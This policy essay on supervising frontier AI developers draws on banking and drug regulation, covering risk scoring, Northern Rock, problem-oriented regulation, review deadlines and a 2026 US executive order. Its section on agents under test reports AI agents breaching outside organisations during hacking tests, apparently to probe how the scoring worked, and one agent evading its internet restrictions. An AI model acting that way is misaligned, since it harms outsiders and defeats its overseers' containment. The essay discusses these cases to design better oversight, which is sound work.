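Officials have little evidence with which to correct their estimates of rare events. At a 0.01% chance per developer per year, five developers would produce one disastrous attack every 2,000 years on average. Suppose the regulator has watched them for four years, or 20 developer-years, without seeing one. If the chance is the same every year and at every developer, a yearly probability as high as 14% per developer would still produce this record about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Officials therefore can't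 tell from the record whether the danger is remote or pressing. Yet if the true figure is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the score rises from $10 million to $100 million and the attack goes far ahead of everything else on the list. Black and Baldwin call this uncertainty, as opposed to risk, and complain that the language of risk scoring hides it.

A score that combines probability and impact can mislead a regulator about extreme harms even when the probability is right. The leak and the attack have the same score, but a developer could pay for the damage from the leak out of its revenue, whereas nobody could reverse the harm from the attack. A regulator that treats the two as equal gives no extra weight to irreversible harm, perhaps without noticing. It would do better to record impact separately and look into every potential harm above a certain size, however improbable it seems.

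Officials who apply the formula to one firm at a time will miss risks that firms share. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance a year of a security failure costing $100 million. Each scores $1 million, for a total of $5 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of all five happening in the same year is one in ten billion. Now suppose all five developers use the same security software and would fail together, and that five failures at once would overwhelm the people who repair them and cost $5 billion in total. The expected damage is then 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million a year. Each developer's own score is still $1 million, so officials who score them separately would not see the increase.

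### Black and Baldwin's criticisms

A regulator cannot decide what to do next from a risk score alone, even an accurate one. Black and Baldwin show this with two imaginary companies. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk, but it has many sites and disorganised managers, so £5,000 of enforcement work only brings the risk down to 70. Millco presents 80 units on a single site with cooperative managers, and the same £5,000 brings it down to 20. A regulator that always picks the company with the highest score will visit Scatterco and remove 20 units of risk, when it could have removed 60 at Millco.

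Black and Baldwin advise against including a firm's willingness to cooperate in its score. If resistance raises the score, the regulator spends most of its money where it achieves least, and if resistance lowers the score, firms learn that being difficult keeps inspectors away. They recommend assessing cooperation separately, so that officials must choose openly between working on the largest risk and achieving the largest reduction in risk. They also concede that a regulator often can't predict how much its work will reduce a rare and unusual risk. Most of the severe harms from frontier AI fall into this category.

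Their other criticisms concern the people who do the scoring. When some regulators checked old assessments against what later happened, they found that supervisors had overrated firms' management and controls by about 30%. Officials also become attached to the dangers already in their model, which Black and Baldwin call "model myopia". Following the framework is the safest course for an official's career, so a new danger that fits none of its categories may get no attention. Sir Philip Hampton's 2005 review of British regulation recommended some random inspections as a check, but Black and Baldwin reply that these only help if the inspectors put the usual framework aside. During the financial crisis, Canada's banking regulator set up a committee of supervisors and senior managers to look for emerging risks.

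A risk score also makes a political choice look technical, because somebody has to decide how much harm the regulator will accept and which firms will get little attention. Regulators may also weigh risks by how much they could damage the regulator's own reputation. A rail regulator may concentrate on crashes that kill many people at once and neglect common small accidents that together kill as many.

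Black and Baldwin propose "really responsive regulation", in which regulators adapt to five things: the behaviour and culture of firms, the institutions around the regulator, the way its tools affect one another, its own performance, and change over time. Regulators should do so separately for each of their tasks, which are detecting problems, developing responses, enforcing them, assessing the results and modifying the approach. Using one tool can weaken another, as when enforcement makes firms less willing to share information. An Australian lawyer joked that firms hand over information when the country's prudential regulator asks for it, but call their lawyers when ASIC, the securities regulator, asks. The prudential regulator supervises closely without relying on formal enforcement, while ASIC had turned to deterrence. Similarly, an AI regulator that fined a developer over a candid incident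 report might get less candid reports afterwards.

The proposal works better as a checklist than as a plan of work. It covers nearly everything that can go wrong with a scoring system, but a small agency that tried to consider five factors for each of five tasks would have 25 things to think about before it examined anything. Black and Baldwin admit that the list may look daunting but argue that regulatory failure costs far more.

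### Northern Rock

The FSA had one of the best-known scoring systems, which countries as different as France and Colombia copied. Its supervision of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender based in Newcastle, shows how such a system can fail. In September 2007 the bank suffered the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. It depended heavily on borrowing from wholesale money markets, while many of its rivals had large deposits from savers, and the Bank of England had to rescue it. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* held the bank's directors mainly responsible for its difficulties.

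The FSA rated Northern Rock a high-impact firm, so it knew that a failure would matter. But about 18 months before the run, an FSA panel concluded that the bank merited the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, later told Parliament that the three-year gap was inadequate. Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reports that he also said only three of the FSA's more than 2,000 staff worked permanently on the bank, although other teams visited it.

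Sants had the FSA's internal auditors examine how it had supervised the bank since January 2005. The Financial Services Authority published a summary in March 2008 that listed four failings:

- Supervisors did not engage enough with the bank, and in particular did not press its managers on how changing markets threatened its business model.
- Line managers did not adequately check the quality and rigour of the supervision.
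- Too few people directly supervised the bank.
- The FSA did not do enough to make sure that supervisors used all the information it had about the risks.

*The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that FSA supervisors held eight of their regular meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007, none in 2005. Five took place on a single day and two by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings, though the two figures may not cover the same period. Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, the FSA's list of steps that a firm must take to reduce its risks. Three heads of department were responsible for the bank in turn, and until February 2007 teams that mainly supervised insurers oversaw it. The FSA also did not require supervisors to give its risk panels any developed financial analysis, so a panel could approve lighter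 supervision without seeing how unusual the bank's funding was.

Rosemary Hilary, the FSA's director of internal audit, defended the risk-based framework and blamed how supervisors had applied it. The summary placed Northern Rock at the extreme end of the firms the auditors had reviewed, and the FSA's board added that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. An agency reviewing itself has some reason to prefer this diagnosis, since correcting one team is easier than admitting that the whole design is wrong.

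Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman later in 2008, was harsher. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) records his view that the FSA's supervision of HBOS, a much larger bank that also failed, was competent but followed a mistaken philosophy. Supervisors examined each bank's structures, processes and reporting lines but left business strategy to the bank. Turner thought the FSA's most important failure was missing the risk building up across the system. He quoted an FSA director as saying that perfect supervision of Northern Rock within the same structure would have made "almost no difference" to the wider crisis.

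Northern Rock's supervisors relied on a reassuring assessment instead of examining the bank, while HBOS's supervisors did examine the bank but missed a danger that many banks shared. Neither case proves that risk-based supervision can't work. Black and Baldwin point out that banks in Australia and Canada, whose regulators had well-developed risk-based systems, came through the crisis far better than banks in other Western countries.

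An AI regulator could easily repeat the Northern Rock mistake. A developer with polite staff, thorough documents and no known accidents would get a low probability score and then longer gaps between reviews, even as it changed how it trained its models. To fix this, the FSA set a minimum number of supervisors for every high-impact firm, and an AI regulator could do the same for every frontier developer. A good score would then reduce only the supervision above that minimum. The regulator should start hiring early, because the FSA had filled only 38% of 218 extra supervisory posts by November 2008 and about 90% by June 2009.

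### Sparrow's problem-solving procedure

Sparrow's alternative to relying on scores, which he sets out in *The Regulatory Craft*, is to organise part of an agency's work around specific harms. Officials choose one harm, form a team to reduce it, and disband the team when they have succeeded. The procedure runs in this order:

1. **Name the harm.** The team describes it precisely enough for two officials to agree on whether it has happened. "Unsafe workplaces" is too broad to work on, and one worker's fall is too narrow.
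2. **Measure it.** The team finds out how often the harm occurs, where, and to whom, before anyone tries to fix it.
3. **Define success.** The team chooses the result it wants and a date for checking. If it waited until afterwards, it could pick whichever figure had improved.
4. **Design a response.** The team considers every tool it has, including advice, publicity, new rules and prosecution, and fits them to the causes of the harm.
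5. **Monitor.** The team checks whether the measure is moving and changes the response if it is not.
6. **Close or reopen.** Once the harm has fallen far enough, the staff move to another problem. Someone keeps a light watch and reopens the project if the harm returns.

Slips and trips at work, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tries to reduce, suit this procedure very well. Black and Baldwin explain that these accidents are so frequent, and firms report them so regularly, that the HSE can see in which industries and circumstances they tend to occur. It can then compare changes in the numbers with changes in its own methods. The evidence is still imperfect, because accident numbers may fall for reasons unrelated to the regulator.

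Most agencies spend most of their time on standing programmes, such as annual inspections, licensing and complaint lines. Staff running a programme apply a given tool to whatever arrives, rather than starting from a harm and looking for the right tool, as they would in a project. Programmes have no natural end, and managers tend to judge them by volume. Black and Baldwin report that the HSE could only move towards risk-based work after its sponsoring department stopped using the number of inspections as a key measure of its performance.

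A regulator needs both programmes and projects. Programmes supply the reports in which officials first notice a pattern, and the law may require some inspections anyway. Projects compete for staff with programmes and with emergencies. The HSE, for example, was spending about 60% of its inspection resources on investigating accidents before prosecutions. A project team that must show a measurable reduction will also be tempted to choose a harm that is easy to count. For catastrophes that have never happened, the team can count the smaller failures that would probably come first.

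### Agents under test in 2026

A smaller failure of this kind occurs when AI agents attack outside computers during a developer's own tests. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 700 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

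Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In early September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, the Associated Press reported. Press Trust of India described a further case on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

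A team following Sparrow's procedure would first have to define the harm. A workable definition is an AI agent under test or in training using or attacking an outsider's computer without permission. This covers all these events, including the chatbot case, in which the reports mention no damage. "Dangerous AI agents" would also include criminals who misuse a released model, which is a different problem with different remedies, while "faults in OpenAI's July test" would leave out Anthropic.

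Measuring the harm is harder than counting disclosures. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have looked for any. The team would ask every developer to search its records over the same period, and divide the number of incidents by the number of test and training runs in which agents might have reached the internet. It would also measure how long incidents went undiscovered. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, and four days after the victim made it public. At Anthropic, about three months or more passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure.

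The team would then define success. A low rate of incidents combined with a test of detection would be a safer target than zero incidents, which a developer could achieve by not looking for them. For example, officials could arrange harmless drills at each developer and require its staff to notice nine out of ten within an hour, and to warn anyone affected by a real incident within a day. These numbers are only illustrations and might prove too strict or too lax after the first round of measurements.

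The response should depend on the causes. If a test is misconfigured, a second person could check the settings before it starts. If agents get past restrictions that their developer believed were sound, the developer needs stronger restrictions and someone monitoring the run who can stop it. People outside the developers also need support, such as a contact at each company who will answer when they report an attack.

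Both developers took steps of their own in August. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The chatbot case came about a month after OpenAI's announcement. A regulator that had closed its file when the developers announced their pauses would have had to reopen it in September, so monitoring has to continue after a firm reports fixing a fault.

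A horizontal examination, in which officials put one question to several firms at once, suits this problem much better than separate reviews of each release. These incidents happened during testing and training, when there may be no release to review, and one of the three Anthropic models involved was internal. Even when a developer applies to release a model, the reviewers will mostly ask what it could do once people are using it. They might treat an escape during testing as a fault in that model and stop pursuing it when the next model arrives, although the developer may run the same test systems for years.

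Comparing developers also reveals patterns that no single developer's file would show. Similar escapes at two companies within a few months suggest a common cause, whereas one escape at one company could be bad luck. Officials examining all the developers together could find out whether they used the same testing software or contractor, or had made the same mistaken assumption about what would keep an agent contained. They could also see which developer's precautions worked best and ask the others why they had not adopted them. Favouritism would be easier to spot too, because every firm would face the same question.

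*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional story by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation about a regulated AI company, includes a similar arrangement. Specialists in each type of risk test every developer, while a separate team stays at each company and gets to know it. The story isn't evidence that the arrangement would work. But the division of labour makes sense, because the resident team would know whom to ask about a test that went wrong, and the specialists would know whether the answer was normal for the industry.

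A horizontal examination would probably save effort as well. The four imaginary developers make 24 releases a year between them, so release reviewers would have to ask 24 times how a company contains its agents. A specialist team that visited each developer twice a year could ask eight times instead. Release reviewers could then check that the developer had passed its latest examination and had not changed its test systems since.

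The method is too slow for an attack in progress, which calls for an immediate report and someone with the power to stop the run. Developers may also object to showing their security arrangements to officials who will visit a rival the following week, so the team would need strict rules on what it could pass on. If officials told every developer to adopt the same precautions, one undiscovered flaw could leave them all exposed at once, a shared risk that firm-by-firm scores do not measure. The regulator could reduce that risk by specifying the result, such as detection within an hour, and letting each developer choose how to achieve it.

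## Setting time limits for reviewing a release

Horizontal examinations can remove some questions from the review of each release, but officials still have to judge the new model, and someone has to decide how long they may take. Legislatures often use time limits to control regulators. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, explain that Congress gives decisions to an agency because the agency knows more about the subject, so Congress can rarely say in advance what the agency should decide, but it can still set a deadline for the decision.

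A review clock is the time a regulator has to decide on a release, together with the rules for its start, pauses and expiry. These rules can matter more than the number of days, which public argument tends to focus on. A 30-day review can last half a year if officials may pause the clock whenever they like. If a 90-day clock starts while the developer is still training the model, officials may have only a week to test the finished version.

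### The parts of a review clock

The FDA's review clock for a new drug starts when the company submits its application (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). An AI regulator could start its clock when the developer gives notice of a release, delivers a complete file, or gives officials access to the finished model. Developers gain most from a clock that starts at notice, because they can send a one-page letter and use up review time before officials have anything to test. Starting the clock at access to the finished model favours the regulator and gives a developer in a hurry a good reason to hand the model over promptly.

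Developers may keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the law also needs to say which changes restart the clock. A fair compromise is to restart it only if the model has become more capable, and for officials to repeat only the tests that a change could affect. Developers would then not be punished for fixing faults that the review found, and they could not use the review of a weak early version to release a much stronger one.

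A complete file might contain the developer's own test results, a description of its safeguards, a list of known incidents and a plan for who will get the model. A fixed list like this helps developers because they know what to prepare. If they had to supply "all relevant information" instead, the regulator would have the advantage, since officials could delay a release by asking for more documents without ever having to refuse it. But like other detailed rules, a fixed list can't cover evidence of dangers that nobody has thought of. The regulator could have three days to point out gaps, after which it would have to treat the file as complete. Officials could still ask new questions later, but this would not extend the time limit.

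A regulator that can pause the clock freely need never miss a deadline, because it can always find another question to ask. Refusals can serve the same purpose. Carpenter and colleagues note that when the FDA rejects a drug shortly before a deadline, it often hands work back to the company, at little risk to its own reputation. Developers would also like to pause the clock, for example to repair a fault, and that does the public no harm if the model stays out of use in the meantime. Officials should be able to pause only while they wait for something that the developer alone can supply, not because they are short of staff, and they should give the reason in writing. The regulator should also publish the total time from notice to decision, because a review with a 30-day clock and two ten-day pauses takes 50 days.

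If the regulator misses the deadline, the law can allow the release, bar it, or let the regulator extend the review if it gives reasons. Allowing the release favours the developer and rewards it for answering questions slowly. It also lets models through when the regulator has too few staff to finish reviewing them. The Rose Sheet's *EWG Seeks Realistic FDA Review Deadlines In Sunscreen Innovation Act* reports a similar concern from the Environmental Working Group, an American campaign group, which supported a bill to speed up the review of sunscreen ingredients but did not want certain ingredients to reach the market automatically whenever the FDA missed a deadline.

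If a model stays barred from release after the regulator misses its deadline, the regulator has the advantage, because it can delay the model by doing nothing. Drug companies are in this position, since they must still wait for approval when the FDA misses a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the FDA then has far less incentive to hurry, because the drug can no longer count towards its yearly target. In Pink Sheet's *FDA Communication On Missed Deadlines Can Help Avoid Drug Review Limbo*, former FDA official Bruce Burlington suggested that the agency should give the company a new target date whenever it misses a deadline.

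Letting the regulator extend the deadline if it gives reasons is the most even-handed choice, although it favours the regulator if officials can do so repeatedly. The law could allow one extension of fixed length and require a senior official to name the unanswered question. If officials still have not decided by the end of the extension, the right default depends on whether the developer can undo the release. If the model will stay on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it later, so the law could let the release go ahead. If the developer plans to let anyone download the model, which cannot be undone, the law should bar the release until officials have decided.

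### Evidence from drug deadlines

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which drug companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more staff, and the agency worked to deadlines. It had six months to review "priority" drugs, which offered a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months to review the rest, cut to ten months in 1997. The FDA had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

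The fees gave the FDA a strong reason to be punctual. The penalty for missing a deadline is quick and certain, while the damage from a bad approval may take years to appear. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, worked with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn to compare the safety of drugs approved shortly before a deadline with that of drugs approved at other times. Carpenter also built a mathematical model, trained on past data to make decisions as the FDA did, and varied the deadlines and the reward for meeting them. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), he found that decisions piled up near the deadline and contained more errors.

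Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, denied that the deadlines affected safety, and FDA staff challenged the study in a letter. Carpenter admitted mistakes in his data but stood by his conclusion. According to Fierce Healthcare, his revised figures for 1993 to 2005 show that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs (about 11). At the 5% rate, about four of the near-deadline drugs would have had problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine extra drugs.

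The 2012 follow-up first tested whether the deadlines changed the FDA's timing. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008, estimating how likely it was to approve a drug in each month that the drug remained under review. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate for priority drugs was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For other drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 under the 12-month deadline and in month 10 under the 10-month deadline. Faster work in general would not explain why the peak moved with the deadline.

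They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, comparing those approved in the two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the year of submission, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, priority status, and the company's experience.

| Later event | Odds for near-deadline drugs, compared with other drugs |
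|---|---|
| New "black-box" warning about a serious side effect | 3.27 times as high |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times as high |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form, for any reason | 1.54 times as high, which could be chance |

Near-deadline drugs also had significantly more safety alerts. The estimates are imprecise because serious problems are rare. Given the standard error, the odds of a safety withdrawal could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 32 times as high for near-deadline drugs. Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis after matching these drugs with similar ones approved at other times, but they accept that matching can't rule out hidden differences.

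They suspect that the harm comes from haste at the end of a review, when officials write the warnings on the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff said they worried about rushing to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadline system were also less likely to go to an advisory committee before approval.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reply that the 2012 study failed to account for obvious differences between the drugs that could explain its result, and that its data contained several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added variables, the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had taken a side in the dispute by signing the FDA's 2008 letter, but Carpenter had a side too, and he had already had to correct his data once.

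There is strong evidence that deadlines cause a last-minute rush, but much weaker evidence that the rush makes drugs less safe. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that even if it does, patients may have gained more from faster approvals than they lost. An AI regulator can take simple precautions without waiting for researchers to answer the question. It could require its reviewers to report their main findings a week before the legal deadline, and have a second official check any approval made in the last three days. It could also settle the developer's safeguards and limits on use early, since these serve much the same purpose as a drug label. The target of finishing nine in ten reviews on time is also worth copying. A regulator with 24 releases a year could then finish two late without a penalty, and use the extra time for the hardest cases.

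### An illustrative model of the best length

A simple model shows how the length of a review should depend on the danger, the regulator's skill and the cost of delay. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose a new model has probability *p* of containing a serious flaw, which would cost society *L* if the developer released it. Reviewers find flaws at a rate of *r* a day, so the chance that they have still missed an existing flaw after *t* days is e^(−*rt*). Each day of delay costs society *c*. The expected total cost is

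*pL* e^(−*rt*) + *ct*

One more day of review reduces the expected harm by *rpL* e^(−*rt*) and costs *c*. The review should continue until these are equal, which gives a best length of

*t* = (1/*r*) ln(*rpL*/*c*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The share of flaws that reviewers miss is then *c*/(*rpL*). If *rpL* is smaller than *c*, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best length is zero.

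Suppose a release has a 2% chance (*p*) of containing a flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm (*L*), reviewers find about 5% of the remaining flaws each day (*r* = 0.05), and each day of review costs $2 million (*c*). Without a review, the expected harm is $200 million. The first day of review prevents about $10 million of that harm, five times what it costs. Each later day prevents less, and the benefit falls to the cost after ln(5)/0.05, or about 32 days, which is the best length for the review. A review of that length still misses 20% of flaws.

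| Case | Best length | Flaws missed | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 32 days | 20% | $104 million |
| Reviewers twice as fast (*r* = 0.1) | 23 days | 10% | $66 million |
| Flaw ten times as costly (*L* = $100 billion) | 78 days | 2% | $196 million |
| Delay three times as costly (*c* = $6 million) | 10 days | 60% | $181 million |
| Delay three times as costly, reviewers twice as fast | 12 days | 30% | $132 million |

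Doubling the reviewers' speed shortens the review by nine days and halves the share of flaws they miss, so a government that pays for more capacity can get a review that is both faster and more careful. In this example the extra capacity is worth up to $38 million per release. Doubling *r* always halves the share of missed flaws, but it shortens the review only if *rpL* is more than twice *c*. In the last two rows, delay is so expensive that a slow team should stop early, while a faster team finds enough flaws to justify two more days of review.

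Developers have a reason to exaggerate *c*. A developer will probably quote its lost sales, but society loses less than the developer does if customers wait a month or buy from a rival.

In the model, reviewers keep finding flaws at the same rate. Real reviewers probably find the obvious flaws first and may never find some of the others. If they could never find 20% of flaws, the best review length would fall to about 28 days and they would miss 40% of flaws. Better tests would then help more than a longer time limit. The model also leaves out queues. While a file waits for a free reviewer, each day still costs *c* but nobody is looking for flaws.

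Extreme losses are a deeper problem for the formula, because it weighs catastrophe against ordinary delay at a fixed rate. Multiplying *L* by ten adds only 46 days to the review, however large *L* already is. Many people would reject that tradeoff if the harm were irreversible. They could instead limit the risk, for example to a one in 10,000 chance that a seriously flawed model gets through. With the starting numbers, meeting that limit takes about 106 days, or 53 if the reviewers work twice as fast.

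The assumption that a model is harmless until its release is wrong if the developer's internal use of it causes harm. If 40% of the expected harm would come from that use, delaying the release can prevent only the other 60%, and the best delay falls to about 22 days. Such a model needs at least as much scrutiny, but officials have to begin before the developer starts using it.

The model also assumes that the developer can fix any flaw immediately and for free. If half of all flaws can't be fixed and officials can't stop a release, finding those flaws achieves nothing, and the best review takes only about 18 days. If officials can stop the release, they prevent the harm, but society loses the AI system's benefits, and the formula omits that loss.

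Finally, the formula covers one release at a time, but a regulator has to divide its staff between several. *Time constraints and the opportunity costs of oversight* (Strayhorn, Carrubba and Giles, 2016) models an overseer with limited time and several agents to watch. In the model, the overseer has to balance checking now against keeping time in reserve, because the threat of an audit only works if the overseer has time to carry one out. An AI regulator that committed all its staff to the current release would have nobody to send if another developer reported something alarming.

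### Executive Order 14409 and its 30-day window

The US government already had some early access to models when it began considering a formal review period. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The day before these agreements, reports said the White House was considering a mandatory review.

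President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, according to Tom's Hardware and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trump withdrew the order after technology executives had already gathered at the White House, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump told reporters he disliked "certain aspects" of the order.

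Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* describes a last-minute call in which David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, persuaded him to drop an order that a White House team had spent months negotiating and consulting industry executives about. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could devastate the banking system, was unhappy with the decision. The episode shows how much industry's allies can influence a review period before any regulator applies it.

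Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model still under development was a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency would decide using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

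The order leaves nearly every choice about the review period to the developer. The developer sets the start by choosing when to give access, and the end by choosing when to release. The period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. The order doesn't define a complete file, let officials pause the clock, or give them power to stop a release when the period ends. But the period ends at the first release to partners, so officials may have more time before the public gets the model.

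With the illustrative model's starting numbers, a 30-day review has an expected cost of about $105 million, almost the same as the ideal review, while a 90-day review has one of $182 million. But if a serious flaw would cost $100 billion, the 90-day review has the lower expected cost, at $202 million compared with $506 million for the 30-day review. The better choice depends heavily on how much harm a bad release could do, which nobody could measure in May 2026.

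The White House said in early August that it had completed the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on it told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Review before release matters more for open models, because nobody can recall them afterward. The framework also lacked a clear definition of "state-of-the-art".

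CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still confidential by 10 September, and that neither the government nor the developers had to say which models had been reviewed. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how many days officials took or whether a review changed anything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". This is evidence that the framework was in use, but a developer may find a review productive because it is easy to pass.

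Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had not given the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, though the institute had tested Astra before its release. The request could make reviews slower. If an American review takes 30 days and a British one takes 15, doing one after the other takes 45 days instead of the 30 needed to do both at once. A developer that won't wait the extra 15 days will release the model without the British tests.

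The request also shows that a voluntary system can put real pressure on a developer. The Greek news site enikos.gr, in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, describes the companies as having to choose between withholding their models from the British institute and risking the White House's displeasure. A legal time limit would at least let them know when that pressure had to end.

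### Saving time without lowering the standard

Early notice is the easiest way for a regulator to shorten the wait for a release without accepting weaker evidence. If a developer tells officials two months ahead what kind of model it is training and when it hopes to release it, the officials can prepare tests and keep reviewers free. The review can then start sooner, with no less time for testing. The US order allows for some early notice, because developers can approach the government about models still under development. But release dates slip, and reviewers kept free for a late model lose time they could have spent on other work. Developers should have to update their dates, and officials should have other tasks ready for the team, such as preparing the next horizontal examination.

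Under rolling submission, the developer delivers each part of the file when it is ready. Officials could read the security plan and comment on the design of the tests while training continues, much as the FDA follows drug trials in progress. If reading takes ten days of a 30-day review, reading the documents early could cut the review to 20 days. Early documents may describe a model that later training has changed, so the developer should finish with a signed list of changes, and officials should repeat a sample of the early tests. Rolling submission could also make officials less independent, because those who have spent two months helping to improve a file may find it hard to reject. Someone who took no part in those discussions should therefore make the final decision.

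Scaling the review to the change in capability can save the most staff time. In the first section's example of 24 releases a year, a six-week review of each was too much for a regulator with staff for two reviews at a time. Suppose only six of the releases are major and need six weeks, while the other 18 are small updates that need one week. The average number of reviews in progress falls from 2.8 to (6 × 6 + 18 × 1)/52, or about one. The British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, used a similar idea to defend its work to a parliamentary committee, saying that it tests models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

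Officials have to know how much a model has changed before they review it, but developers have a reason to call every update small. Small updates can also add up. If ten updates each improve a model's score on a dangerous task by 5%, the score rises by 63% in total, although no single update looks important. Officials should compare each model with the last one that had a full review, run a few quick tests of their own on every release, and choose some small updates at random for full review.

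Staged release gives a model to a few partners first and to the public later. It reduces the cost of delay, because some users already have the model, and limits the harm from a flaw while the review continues. Suppose the partners account for half the cost of delay but only a tenth of the possible loss. With the other starting numbers unchanged, the illustrative model supports giving partners access at once and making the public wait about 44 days. The expected cost is about $84 million, compared with $104 million for a single release after 32 days.

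This calculation assumes that the partners can keep the model secure. If it is stolen from one of them, the first stage may do as much damage as a full release. Careful partners are also unlikely to misuse a model as criminals would, so a month without incidents among them is little evidence of what the public will do with it, and officials still have to test for misuse themselves.

Early access is also valuable to the partners. A bank or software company that gets a model a month before its competitors can use it to find weaknesses in its own systems and to win customers. The US order lets the government help choose who gets this advantage, so officials could favor companies they like. That would be harder if the government published its selection criteria and the partners' names, and set a date by which the first stage must end or a senior official must explain why it continues.

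## Examining a developer and its model within the time available

A developer can produce far more evidence about a model than any team of examiners could read, so the quality of their review depends heavily on what they look at first, however long the law gives them. Bank supervisors have had this problem for decades. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York handles it at some of the world's largest banks.

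### The order of work

The New York Fed's supervisors rely mainly on continuous monitoring. They meet regularly with a bank's managers and read the reports that the bank writes for its executives. They receive too many reports to study in full, so they look mostly for changes. If something puzzles them, they can begin "enhanced" monitoring, a closer look at one topic with extra meetings, special requests for data and tests of a few transactions. A formal examination involves similar work but more procedure, including a letter to the bank, a memo that sets the questions, a closing meeting and a written report.

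According to Eisenbach and colleagues, routine monitoring and other everyday tasks took about 60% of the staff time spent on the largest firms in 2014. Horizontal reviews took 16%, examinations of single firms 13% and enhanced monitoring 11%. Teams often prefer enhanced monitoring to a formal examination, which takes longer to start and finish. An AI regulator with a month to review a release would probably make the same choice, and keep formal examinations for disputes that need a complete record.

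The Fed leaves each bank responsible for managing its own risks and checks that the bank has good procedures for doing so. An examiner of a frontier developer can also start with procedures, then go deeper in four steps.

The examiner first reads the developer's records of how it decided that the model was safe enough. These should show who made the decision, which results they relied on, who could have stopped the release, and whether anyone objected. Bank supervisors ask managers questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" If a developer can't answer a question like this, the examiner looks more closely at that decision next.

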